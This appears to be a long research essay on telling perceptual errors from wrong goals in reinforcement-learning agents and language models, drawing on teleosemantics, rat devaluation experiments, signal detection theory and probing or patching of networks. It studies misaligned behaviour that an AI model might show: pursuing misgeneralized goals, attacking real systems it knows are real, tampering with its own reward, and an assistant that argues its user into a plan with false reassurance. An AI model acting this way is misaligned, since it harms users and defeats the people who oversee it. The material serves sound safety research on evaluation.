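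Features kept by accident are harder to handle. Butlin mentions a well-known counterexample in which a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, though poisoning people is not the leak's function. Again following Shea, Butlin avoids a general rule and counts only particular processes, such as natural selection and learning from feedback, that build complex features able to produce an outcome robustly. This excludes the leak, but it doesn't tell us whether training preserved a given part of a network for its effects, or whether that part is a by-product or a remnant of the random starting weights. An investigator would have to establish this circuit by circuit.

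*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) adds that teleosemantics presupposes a system that already uses its states in an organized way. A network that has learned little more than to move right may not yet do so. On balance, the case for functions in trained networks is fairly good in general but often weak for a particular circuit.

Butlin applies a stricter standard for having a goal. An image classifier can have parts with functions, but it has no goal, because its training treats each image separately and its answer never affects which image it sees next. Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent based on what its actions lead to, so it can strengthen a jump that earns no reward but brings the coin within reach. By this standard the CoinRun agent has a goal, but a second network trained on labelled examples to copy the agent's moves would not, even if the two played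 identically.

### What the feedback responded to

If training creates functions, they depend on what the feedback responded to. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that Poland has moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news has hardly spread and a language model still says the capital is Warsaw. If the model learned only by predicting the next word of existing text, its answer is a success, because most people would still write "Warsaw". If the model was also trained on human ratings of its answers, and the raters favoured true answers, the same answer is a failure.

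*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion. It distinguishes a model's proximate function, predicting the next word or part of a word, from the ultimate functions the model serves by doing so. Ratings for truthfulness can give a model the ultimate function of stating facts. A false statement is then a misrepresentation, no matter how often the model makes one. *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* (Mallory) applies Millikan's framework to a simpler case, the lists of numbers that one algorithm learns for representing words. It classes them as pushmi-pullyu representations that describe the contexts in which words appear.

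A weak point in the argument from ratings is that raters reward what they believe to be true, so training on their ratings selects both for true answers and for answers that raters will believe. Williams holds that the truth of the answers drives the process, but someone could say the same of the raters' opinions. Whenever the raters are wrong, the function of giving true answers and the function of giving answers that raters believe require different outputs.

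Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more speculatively, that a model trained only on written records of a board game may acquire the function of predicting legal moves, because learning the rules is the most efficient way to predict the text. If a means to success can become a function, then running to the right could become one too.

### Coin or wall

The CoinRun agent was rewarded for reaching the coin and would have earned nothing by running to a wall with no coin beside it. So in Sober's terms, there was selection *of* running to the wall but selection *for* reaching the coin. On this reading, the function of the circuit that drives the run is to reach coins, and running to a wall without one is an error.

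The coin seems to have had little effect inside the network, though, since hiding it hardly changed the agent's reward. Neander's theory ties content to what a system responds to, so the wall is a better candidate for the content than the coin.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) starts instead from the algorithm that a network approximately carries out. Suppose a network nearly implements an algorithm for judging whether two things are the same. If it treats two different inputs as the same and gives the wrong label, it has misrepresented them. To apply this approach to the CoinRun agent, we first have to pick the algorithm. "Go to the coin" and "run right" fit the training levels equally well, but only "run right" fits the levels with moved coins, and judged against "run right", the agent makes no error when it passes the coin.

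Neither reading is much use for diagnosis as it stands. The trouble with reading content from reward is that it tends to acquit every agent whose designers chose the right reward:

1. The reward was correct, so it came only from the intended outcome.
2. Training preserved the agent's circuits because they produced that outcome, so producing it is their function.
3. What the agent's goal is about depends on this function.
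4. The agent therefore has the intended goal, and anything bad it does off-distribution is some type of mistake.

No step in the argument depends on how the agent behaves off-distribution or what happens inside it. By that argument, Agent C, which attacks systems it knows to be real, would have the intended goal as long as its training reward was correct. Goal misgeneralization could then never involve a wrong goal, because by definition it follows training on a correct reward.

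If we instead read content from the cue the network actually uses, the disjunction problem returns, and every competent failure counts as evidence of a wrong goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar complaint about systemic theories of function, which define a part's function as its contribution to what the whole system does. Critics say these theories can't adequately account for malfunction.

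The conclusion that the agent has the right goal is less secure than it looks, because reward is only one stage in a chain. The circuit moves the agent to the right, so the agent reaches the coin, the program issues a reward, and the algorithm strengthens the circuit. Training selected for all of these stages. Papineau's rule of choosing the most immediate result would make the goal "move right", which the designers did not intend. Butlin explains an agent's actions by their contribution to greater reward, and if greater reward were the goal, an agent that tampered with its own score would be succeeding. The goal is "reach the coin" only if we choose the stage that the designers cared about.

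Even when we can rule out a wrong goal, that doesn't show that the agent has a false belief. The part of the network that detects coins might work perfectly while the part that should make the agent pursue them fails.

### A dispute about a word

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares makes a similar argument about the term "goal misgeneralization", which he says covers two different problems and describes neither well. In both, designers train an AI to make people happy, and it appears to do so. In the first, the AI pursues a concept of happiness that agrees with ours in training but not in extreme situations, so a powerful version might keep people isolated and drugged. In the second, the AI had a mixture of goals, none of them anything like happiness, that happened to balance in training and no longer do.

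Soares thinks the word fits the second case especially badly, and compares that case to human evolution. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for leaving descendants, but people who use contraception were never pursuing reproductive fitness, so they haven't extended a concept of it wrongly.

In an online discussion, one of the researchers behind the CoinRun experiment replied to Soares that the first case isn't misgeneralization if drugging people still earns full reward, because the designers then rewarded the wrong thing. The researcher also admitted that the team's definition has flaws and that it is doubtful to extend a reward function beyond the training distribution. Another commenter argued that "goal misgeneralization" refers to the behavioural goal, the one that best predicts what the system does, and implies nothing about any goal inside the system. A classifier that learned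 to recognize huskies by the snow around them is a comparable case.

Others disagreed about whether "mis-" implies that there was a natural, correct way to generalize. One preferred "malgeneralization", for a result that the programmer merely dislikes. Steven Byrnes replied that programmers already say their software did the wrong thing when it departs from the plan in their heads. That seems enough to justify "misgeneralization", because the designers' plan is a good standard for calling behaviour bad, and using it doesn't commit anyone to a view about what the network's states mean. Soares's objection still holds against the stronger reading that the agent acquired the intended goal and then applied it wrongly, which is the reading the acquittal argument leads to.

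### A thousand agents with similar training

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents and found that agents with the same reward and training procedure often behave differently off-distribution. This suggests that reward does not determine which goal drives an agent's behaviour.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek began with the maze experiment on colour and shape. In its later version, an agent learns to reach a yellow line and then has to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually goes for the gem. They noticed that the software shrinks each image before passing it to the agent, which made the red line vanish about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. Some of the apparent preference for yellow may therefore have come from agents that could not see the red line.

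The researchers removed this problem by building a small maze with no dead ends and objects in pure colours. They trained agents in batches, usually of 100, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the starting weights and the selection of training levels. They tested each agent on the same 1,000 levels. A trained agent typically reached an object in about 4 steps, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. Agents stepped on an invisible object by accident about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

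In the first batch, most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference and were just as competent. When a green line replaced the red one, many preferred the line and others still preferred the gem.

The researchers attribute much of this to the network receiving images as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel. An agent that relies on red will not target a pure green line. A new batch of agents, trained on plain black backgrounds, split roughly evenly between choosing a red line and a green one. An agent's choice in that test accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

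The researchers acknowledge that the explanation is incomplete. They trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background and expected no goal misgeneralization, because the agents could detect the line through only one channel. But these agents also split roughly evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. There were also rare exceptions. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

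If we infer goals from reward, every agent in a batch has the same goal, so this method can't explain why the agents chose differently. Strictly speaking, their histories did differ, because each agent had its own starting weights and its own sample of levels. But the reward never favoured one colour channel over the other, and training did not select the starting weights. The study also illustrates how closely perception and preference can be mixed. An agent that passes a green line because it uses only the red channel may have a "preference" that consists entirely of what it can detect.

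Later work by Brown and Young points partly the other way. They modelled 298 maze agents with a single set of 57 fitted numbers, and predicted each agent's preferences in new mazes from the sequence of targets it had trained on. A model fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of agents with two. This suggests training can have quite regular effects, but they trained each agent with a single seed, so the results can't show how far agents with the same training would differ. The model also depends on estimates, made from off-distribution behaviour, of how readily the network learns each colour and shape and confuses one with another. Shape tended to matter more than colour in their agents, which they could not have learned from a description of what earned reward.

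### What a state is for and what it will do

What a state is supposed to track and what will steer the agent's behaviour next are separate questions. Abram Demski, who writes about teleosemantics for AI safety researchers, identifies the meaning of a symbol with what the symbol has been optimized to reflect accurately. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a follow-up to Demski's post, separates two senses of "optimized". A thing may have an optimizer in its history, or its present structure may reflect optimization regardless of its history. An accurate textbook that formed by chance in a cloud of space dust would be optimized only in the second sense. The follow-up treats both senses as reasonable.

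When deciding whether to deploy an agent, what steers its behavior matters more than what it was rewarded for. Suppose two teams train CoinRun agents on identical levels with the same seed. One team's program rewards touching the coin, and the other's rewards reaching the spot at the far right where the coin always stands. Both programs give reward at the same moments, so training makes the same adjustments and produces two identical networks. If we define goals by reward, the first agent's goal is to reach coins and the second's is to reach the end of the level. When the coin is somewhere else, both agents run past it. The first team can therefore conclude that its agent has the right goal without learning what the agent will do or whether telling it where the coin is would help.

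Butlin's account allows for this. It concerns the standards for judging an agent's actions, and Butlin says it does not describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind.

Still, there are good reasons to ask about function. The correction test requires the experimenter to give the agent a true belief, which takes some account of what would make the agent's states true. A list of what triggers a state doesn't provide that account. Knowing the function also helps predict how an agent will change if the same feedback continues. An agent that runs right regardless of where the coin is does well only until moved coins appear in training, when the reward starts to discourage the habit. Such predictions are important for systems that keep learning after deployment.

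A diagnosis could use function to interpret the states that carry information about the world, and identify the agent's goal by what it steers towards across a range of information. The agent's beliefs could then be false, and a correct reward would not guarantee a correct goal. The drawback is that content would no longer have a single source. Papineau, for example, would have to stop deriving the content of beliefs from the content of desires. The method also needs an agent in which some states carry information and others direct its actions, which may not be true of the CoinRun network.

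## Behavioural tests

When a rat presses a lever for food, the reason is unclear in the same way as it is for the CoinRun network. The rat may press because it wants food and believes pressing produces it, or training may simply have linked the movement to the sight of the lever. Psychologists have designed experiments to find out which, and some can also be used on artificial agents.

The trade-off between belief and utility applies to animals too, as the philosopher Jonathan Bennett notes in *How to read minds in behavior* (1991). In *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* (1990), he says that nobody can interpret a single episode, so researchers have to study how behaviour varies over whole classes of sensory input. A behavioural test does this by changing one thing about the agent's situation, ideally something that matters to one explanation and not to the other.

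### Making the outcome worthless

An experimenter can change how much the agent values the outcome. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and also gave them a second type that did not depend on pressing. The rats got the two foods on separate days in the first experiment and alternately within each session in the second. Adams and Dickinson then gave half the rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the other half, the controls, an aversion to the free food. When the rats were allowed to press the lever again, pressing no longer produced anything. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the controls.

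Pressing produced no food in the final test, so the rats couldn't learn during the test that the lever now brought something disgusting. They had to combine what they had learned about the lever with what they had learned later about the food. The control rats had also acquired an aversion, and a later test confirmed that it was about as strong, so a general loss of appetite doesn't explain the difference.

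Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defend a standard they proposed five years earlier. They would explain an animal's action by belief and desire only if experiments show that it depends on both a desire for the outcome and a belief that the action brings the outcome about. According to *Actions and Habits*, researchers assess the desire criterion by checking whether the action changes when the value of the outcome changes, and the belief criterion by checking whether that change comes about through the learned connection between action and outcome.

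Experimenters can also alter the connection itself, for example by making each press stop the food, as *The three principles of action* describes. A rat that presses in order to get food should then stop pressing. Some behaviour that looks purposeful fails this test. Heyes and Dickinson report on a pigeon that pecked at a visual signal because food had always followed it. When the experimenters began to withhold the food after each peck, the pecking died out. Food then followed the signal again, and the bird resumed pecking and lost the food. It went through two full cycles in 40 trials. Their critics, Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff, had suggested that such an animal might still believe that its approach brings food, since food does sometimes arrive. Heyes and Dickinson reply that the food arrived when the bird held back, and that getting the food made it start pecking again. A bird acting on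 a belief about what its pecks achieve would have kept holding back.

The lever experiment resembles our problem. In the final test, the control rats pressed the lever for food that no longer came. This was a perceptual error by the working definition, since they wanted food and falsely believed that the lever still produced it. Devaluation shows which outcome the false belief was about.

In CoinRun, an agent that wants coins and wrongly expects one at the far right should stop running to the right once coins lose their value for it. An agent that wants to reach the end wall should keep running. Devaluing the wall instead should have roughly the reverse effect.

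Devaluing coins for a network without changing anything else is difficult. Rats can learn in their home cage, far from any lever, that a food makes them ill. But an experimenter would probably have to retrain the network with a penalty for touching coins, which might directly weaken its running or teach it to see coins it had missed before. Following Adams and Dickinson's use of a control group, the experimenter could partly address this by giving a second copy of the network equally strong training against some other object and comparing the two. An experimenter can simply tell people, and perhaps agents that follow instructions, that an outcome no longer counts.

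A negative result is also easy to misread. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of a researcher who makes hungry rats thirsty instead, expecting this to change how hard they work for sugar solution. When it doesn't, the researcher concludes that the rats are not acting on a desire. The researcher has changed the wrong variable, because the switch affects how hard the rats work only if they have previously drunk the solution and eaten food pellets while thirsty. Heyes and Dickinson accept that no single experiment is decisive, but warn against using this to protect belief-desire explanations from every unwelcome result.

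### Habit

Rats don't always pass the devaluation test. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes how rats work less for a food that has lost its value after moderate training, but keep pressing the lever for it after extensive training. Psychologists call the overtrained response a habit. The lever and its surroundings trigger it, without any belief about what pressing does or desire for the food.

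*Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* provides evidence that the devaluation did work on these animals. Rats with an aversion to the food pressed the lever as if the food had not been devalued, yet they visited the food tray less than controls did. They had registered that the food was bad, and this affected their tray visits but not their lever pressing.

Habit can look like a wrong goal. An agent that runs right out of habit will keep doing so after coins are devalued, as would an agent that wants to reach the end wall. An experimenter could distinguish them by devaluing the wall, because only the habitual agent would keep running right. Habit can also make the correction test misleading. Telling the agent where the coin is won't change a habit that never depended on the coin's location, so the misbehaviour will continue as if the agent had a wrong goal. An investigator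 therefore needs some evidence that the behaviour depends on a goal before concluding that the goal is wrong.

Experiments on people suggest some caution about assuming that a network trained for 200 million steps must be running on habit. De Wit's team tried five times to produce habits through long training and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. One group had 6 training trials and the other had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students so. The group with more training was no more inclined to keep pressing for the disconnected wrist. Only one published study, with 31 participants, had found that more training makes people's behaviour more habitual. If this effect doesn't transfer reliably from rats to humans, there is little reason to expect the amount of training to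 indicate habit in a neural network.

de Wit and colleagues also point out that failing the test has two possible causes, an unusually strong habit or unusually weak control by goals. And *Actions and Habits* describes the two systems as working in parallel, with their influences adding up. An agent that slows down after devaluation without stopping may therefore be acting partly on a goal and partly from habit.

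### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose an agent's task is to attack simulated computer systems and leave real ones alone, and it starts attacking more real ones than before. It may have become worse at telling them apart, or it may tell them apart as well as ever but need stronger evidence that a system is real before leaving it alone. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, separates these possibilities.

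The experimenter presents many systems, some real and some simulated, and counts two things. The hit rate H is the share of real systems at which the agent stops. The false-alarm rate F is the share of simulated systems at which it stops. The theory assumes that each system gives the agent a certain amount of evidence for "real", which varies from case to case in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve for real systems is centred at d′/2 and the curve for simulated ones at −d′/2, so d′ is the distance between them. The agent stops whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, c. Both numbers follow from the two rates:

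d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.84) is about 1, because about 84% of the area under the curve lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the mean. The sensitivity, d′, measures how well the agent's responses distinguish real from simulated. The criterion, c, is zero if the agent has no bias for or against stopping and positive if it is reluctant to stop.

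| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 1.99 | 0 |
| 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −1.48 | 1.97 | 0.49 |
| 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.99 | 0 |

Suppose the first row shows the agent's record in familiar conditions. The other two rows have the same hit rate, so an investigator who looked only at attacks on real systems would judge them equally bad. In the second row, the agent distinguishes the systems as well as before but has become reluctant to stop. In the third row, its sensitivity has halved, which suggests it now gets less information from what it reads or makes less use of it.

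A shift in the criterion looks like a change of goal, but it needn't be one. At a given strength of evidence x, the likelihood ratio in favour of "real" is e raised to the power d′ × x. With g and l for the gain and the loss from attacking, as before, an agent that maximizes expected utility sets its threshold at

c = ln[(p(simulated) × g) / (p(real) × l)] / d′

The criterion depends on both how common the agent expects real systems to be and how much it minds attacking one, so belief and utility trade off as before. For agents A and B, the fraction inside the logarithm is 0.95 / 0.45, which gives both a criterion of about 0.37 if their d′ is 2. Each would stop at 73% of real systems and 8% of simulated ones, although A thinks real systems are rare and B doesn't much mind attacking them.

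Using a random draw that both agents trust to make one system in five real again separates them. A's criterion falls to −0.41 and B's rises to 1.07. A now stops at 92% of real systems and 28% of simulated ones, while B stops at only 47% of real systems and 2% of simulated ones. This works only if the agents accept the stated rate, and an agent that suspects a test may not accept it.

Low sensitivity also has a confound, because d′ measures only the information that affects the agent's responses. Agent C, which gains from attacking either type, might stop at 5% of systems of each type for unrelated reasons. Its d′ would then be zero even if it could tell the two types apart perfectly. Similarly, the CoinRun agent might see the moved coin and still ignore it. High sensitivity is more informative, because an agent can't respond differently to two types of system unless something in it distinguishes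 them.

### Separating cues that went together

In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin, the end wall and the far right of the level always coincide. An experimenter can separate them to see which one the agent follows. Moving the coin separates it from the wall and the far right, and making the wall permeable, as Langosco's team did, separates reaching the wall from moving right.

An agent can learn to rely on the wrong cue even when the cues don't coincide perfectly in training. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with cheese in the upper right corner, and the agents later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The team then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training. The agents still relied on the corner unless the region was quite large, which surprised the researchers.

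Cue separation is good at identifying what guides the behaviour but less good at explaining why, since an agent that runs past a moved coin may not want it or may not detect it. To tell which, the experimenter has to put the coin in places that affect whether the agent detects it but not whether the agent wants it. For instance, the coin feature in the network that Hilton's team studied may respond only to coins beside walls. If so, a coin-seeking agent should go to a coin placed beside a wall in the middle of the level, while an agent that doesn't want coins should still ignore it.

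The agent's route can also be informative. Touching the coin ends a CoinRun level, so an agent heading for the coin can ignore monsters just beyond it, while an agent heading for the far right has to get past them. Armstrong and colleagues show a level in which their ordinary agent stays stuck on the left, away from the monsters, while the agent they retrained to pursue the coin jumps straight to it.

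Testers first have to notice which cues occurred together in training, which is easy in CoinRun but may be very hard elsewhere. The method in *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* automates this step by keeping more than one hypothesis about the reward. The agent explores 50 levels with moved coins, mainly by moving right and without reward information, and saves the images from the first 50 time steps. A proprietary algorithm compares these images with rewarded and unrewarded ones from training to produce two candidate rewards, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin. Armstrong's team also tested a "prudent" agent that maximizes the average of the two rewards without human input on which is correct. It got the coin in 65.42% of levels, about midway between the ordinary agent and the one that a human had told which reward to pursue.

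The two candidates describe possibilities that training left open, not what the original agent learned, but that agent should be tested on the images where they disagree most. The prudent agent also doesn't fit the usual categories. If it runs past a coin, the cause may be uncertainty about which reward its designers intended, which a single bit of information from them would resolve. This fault concerns the goal, but a true belief would correct it, as it would a perceptual error.

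### Using the same percept for another purpose

An agent's false belief should cause errors in every task that relies on it. For example, an agent that attacks a real server because it thinks the server is a simulation should also leave that server's customers out when asked to list the customers affected. A wrong goal should affect only the behaviour that serves it, so an agent that knows the server is real and attacks it anyway could still compile the list correctly.

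A language model experiment by Shah's team allows this kind of comparison, though they didn't design it for that purpose. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples in which a computer evaluates an expression with two unknown variables, asking for the value of each before it answers. Gopher correctly handled new expressions with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2 to evaluate, it first asked what 6 was. Shah and colleagues describe the model's goal as asking at least one question before answering.

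The model's other answers are evidence against the idea that it mistook the 6 for an unknown. Given −1 + g, it asked only about g, although a model that took numbers for unknowns should have asked about the 1 too. The model apparently recognized numbers as numbers when it had a real variable to ask about. It may instead have had the goal that Shah's team describes, or just a habit of opening with a question, and the comparison doesn't show which.

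This test can go wrong in at least three ways. The first is that an agent may be able to use information for one purpose but not for another. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, argues that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", with reasons for action that apply only in a particular context. The rats that avoided the food tray but pressed the lever as before showed something similar. So an agent that correctly lists the affected customers may still not have used that knowledge when it decided to attack. Similarly, Gopher might mistake numbers for unknowns only in expressions that contain no letters.

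Another problem is that the agent may need training to do the second task. A network that outputs only moves can't list anything, and teaching it to do so may also teach it to perceive something it didn't perceive when it misbehaved.

Degrees of belief cause a subtler problem. Agent A assigns a probability of 0.05 to the system being real and attacks because its threshold for stopping is 0.10. Suppose A can also warn the system's owner, with a payoff of −1 if the system is simulated and 99 if it is real. Warning is worthwhile whenever the probability that the system is real exceeds 0.01, so A both warns the owner and attacks. A single, quite mistaken belief produced both actions, but somebody reading the record would probably conclude that A knew the system was real and didn't care. To avoid this error, the two tasks need similar thresholds, which an experimenter can only guess at without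 knowing the agent's payoffs.

### Leaving corrective evidence in view

An experimenter can leave evidence of the truth for the agent to find, rather than stating it outright. As the evidence accumulates, it should correct a false belief but not a wrong goal.

The best-known case is an agent that Shah's team trained to visit spheres in the correct order. It followed a misleading bot even though it could observe the penalty for each wrong sphere. The correct order changed between episodes, and in training a bot that visited the spheres in that order was sometimes present. Training did not reward the agent for following the bot, but a separate part of it taught the agent to predict the bot's position. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after the bot disappeared.

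Shah and colleagues note that the agent could in principle easily have realized it was going to the wrong places. They would have liked it to follow the bot at first, notice a penalty, and then explore on its own. They conclude that its goal was to imitate the demonstration.

A strong false belief can explain a few penalties, but not an indefinite series of them. Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that the bot knows the order, and that a penalty while following it is ten times as likely if the bot doesn't. The odds that it does start at 999 to 1, then fall to about 100 to 1 after one penalty, 10 to 1 after two, and even after three. After four, the agent should think it about ten times more likely that the bot doesn't know the order than that it does.

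However, the calculation assumes that the agent treats penalties as evidence about the bot, and its training gave it little reason to. Whenever a bot was present in training, the bot was right, so the agent got penalties only when it departed from the bot's order. It might well have learned that a penalty means it should follow the bot more closely. If so, each penalty would strengthen the false belief. The agent's observations included the reward, so it received the evidence, but that doesn't show it could interpret it. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a false belief. It doesn't rule out habit either, since the agent may simply have learned to follow whatever bot it sees.

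Making the misleading bot vanish partway through might have been a better test. The training bot sometimes did this, and the agent continued in the remembered order, so a desire to stay near the bot can't fully explain its behaviour. Shah's team switched this feature off for the tests. If they had left it on, an agent that only wanted to copy a visible partner would have been free to explore once the bot vanished, whereas an agent that believed the order was correct would have repeated it. An agent that retraced its last route out of habit would also have repeated the order, so this test would still need a check for habit.

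An agent may also see evidence that doesn't bear on its mistaken belief. In another of the team's experiments, an agent in a grid world collected apples for reward and could pick up shields against monsters. The team trained some agents on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested them on 200-step episodes. Later in these episodes, the agents had often destroyed every monster, but they kept gathering shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes largely stopped. The whole grid was visible, so the agents probably didn't falsely believe that monsters were still present. But agents that had hardly ever seen a world without monsters might have expected more to arrive, and seeing none on the grid wouldn't contradict that expectation.

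When an agent works around a correction, that is fairly strong evidence that it has taken the correction in. Carrying on as before is weaker evidence, because an agent that hadn't noticed the correction would do the same. Shah's team imagine an assistant that learned to book restaurant tables before the pandemic. When its user asks for a video call instead, it tries to talk her into the restaurant and falsely reassures her about infection. An assistant that had merely misunderstood what she wanted would have no reason to argue with her.

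### Agents and devices

The grid-world calculation by Langosco and colleagues, which gave the misdirected path a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compares two families of hypotheses. Each "agent" has one square of a 20-by-20 grid as its goal and heads for it, except for a certain share of random moves. Each "device" chooses its move according to what is directly in front of it (an empty cell, a wall, the start or the goal). Averaging over each family gives the probability that an agent, or a device, would produce the observed path.

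For the path to the goal's old position, the negative logarithm of this probability is 14.1 for agents and 30 for devices, so the path is about eight million (e^15.9) times as probable if an agent produced it. For a path that wanders at random because the start has moved, the figures are 72 and 69, which favours a device. Langosco's team scripted these paths instead of recording them from trained networks, so the result only checks the calculation and shows nothing about any network. They say the method quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

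No agent in the family has a false belief. Adding mistaken agents wouldn't help distinguish perceptual error from wrong goals, because an agent that believes the goal is still at the old position takes every step with the same probability as one that wants to reach that position for its own sake.

The scripted paths stop on arrival, which is where these two agents should begin to differ. The one that wants the square should stay, and the one that finds no goal there should start looking. Shah's CoinRun agent offers some evidence of this type because its network had a memory, unlike the one Langosco's team trained. In videos that Shah's team selected, the agent reaches the end of the level, finds no coin, and eventually runs out of time without any reward. That counts against the idea that it wanted the coin and merely expected to find it there, but it isn't decisive. In training, the level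 finished when the agent touched the coin at the end, so the agent had little chance to learn to search for a missing coin.

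## Looking and intervening inside the agent

A psychologist has to infer what a rat expects from its behavior, but researchers studying a neural network can also record its activations (the numbers its units compute as it runs), change any of them, and let the network continue from there. This gives them a way to measure a belief separately from the choices it leads to. They need one because different combinations of probability and utility can lead to the same choices.

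### Read, overwrite, watch

The procedure is the correction test, applied to the agent's internal states:

1. Find an internal state that carries the relevant fact, such as where the coin is or whether a system is real.
2. Read that state while the agent misbehaves, and compare it with the truth.
3. If it is wrong, overwrite it with the correct value, leave everything else alone, and watch what the agent does.

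Suppose an agent is attacking a real system. If its internal state represents the system as "simulated", and the agent stops when the experimenter changes this to "real", it made a perceptual error. If the state already represents the system as "real", the fault lies in how the agent turns that information into action. It may have a wrong goal or a habit of attacking, or part of its network may fail to pass the information on. The experimenter can then change "real" to "simulated". An agent that wants to harm real systems should stop attacking, while one that attacks out of habit should continue, as should Agent C, which gains from attacking either type.

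The result is least informative when the agent's internal state is wrong but correcting it doesn't change the agent's behavior. The agent may have a wrong goal as well as a false belief, or the experimenter may have edited a copy of the information that the agent doesn't act on.

Researchers use three main tools for this. A *probe* is a small separate model that predicts some fact from the network's activations alone. The simplest type, a linear probe, gives each possible answer k a score,

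score(k) = w(k) · g

where g is the list of activations, w(k) is a list of weights learned from labelled examples, and the dot means multiplying the lists item by item and adding up the results. The probe picks the answer with the highest score. *Activation patching* copies activations from one run of the network into another, for example from a run in which the coin was somewhere else. *Steering* adds a chosen list of numbers, called a vector, to the activations in order to push the network towards some behaviour. A probe shows only that information is present, whereas patching and steering can show that it makes a difference.

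In principle, a probe could tell Agent A from Agent B by reading a probability of 0.05 for "real" in one and 0.50 in the other. But this number is the probe's confidence, so a reading of 0.50 might mean that the agent is unsure or that the probe can't read the agent clearly.

### Blinding an agent to one hazard

*Understanding RL Vision* used the procedure in reverse, making an accurate state less accurate. Besides blinding the CoinRun agent to buzzsaws, the researchers separately blinded it to enemies moving left. Over 10,000 levels, this second edit raised the share of levels lost to these enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%, while losses to buzzsaws stayed at about 0.4%. Losses to enemies moving right also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%, perhaps because enemies can turn round. Damaging one part of the agent's perception therefore mostly caused the matching type of failure.

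The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. The edited network lost 12.76% of levels to them, compared with 32.20% for the original network when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible. The network evidently had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Anyone who read only the edited feature would have concluded that the agent couldn't see them, although it was still dodging many, so a false reading in one feature isn't enough to show that the agent has a false belief.

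A false state also doesn't always cause misbehaviour. At one point the network misidentified its own grey-blue character, crouching against a mottled background, as a buzzsaw. Its estimate of success fell from 94% to 85%, but the error was too brief to affect its actions. An investigator who finds a false state alongside a failure still has to correct the state to learn whether it caused the failure.

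### Moving the cheese inside the network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the maze agents from Langosco's team, which was trained with the cheese always in the five-by-five region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. In 5,239 runs where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

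The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the maze. The team inspected them and found 11 in which the high values followed the cheese. They then patched these channels with activations from other mazes. In 40% of 200 mazes, patching from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the agent's most likely move at the point where the routes diverged. Patching from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed the move in 11%. The channels therefore carry mainly the cheese's position, but also some other information.

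The team also tried a cruder edit, setting a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that activation corresponds to. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have other circuits that track the cheese.

Did these edits change where the agent believes the cheese is, or what it wants? Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations and describe the edits as retargeting the agent. Most of their results fit a change of belief better:

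- When the patched activations came from a maze with cheese near the corner, the agent went to that spot. When they came from a maze with cheese far from the corner, it ignored the spot, much as it often ignores real cheese there. The edit seems to have moved the apparent cheese and left the agent's preferences as they were.
- The team made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with it. Removing this vector from the network's activations often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, though not in every maze. It also worked in other mazes, but only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. A loss of appetite for cheese shouldn't depend on where the cheese is.
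- Adding the cheese vector did not make the agent seek cheese more. That is surprising if the vector increases desire, but not if it carries the information that there is cheese at a place where the network has already detected it.

None of this is conclusive, because the network uses the cheese's position only to go there. A state that means "cheese here" would have the same effects as one that means "go here", and the channels may well mean both at once, like Millikan's food call.

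The team also made a "top-right vector", which drew the agent towards the corner. They suggested that it raises the priority of going there, which sounds more like a goal. But they computed it by comparing the original maze with a version in which the agent could reach a square further up, so it may instead carry the false information that a path to the corner is open.

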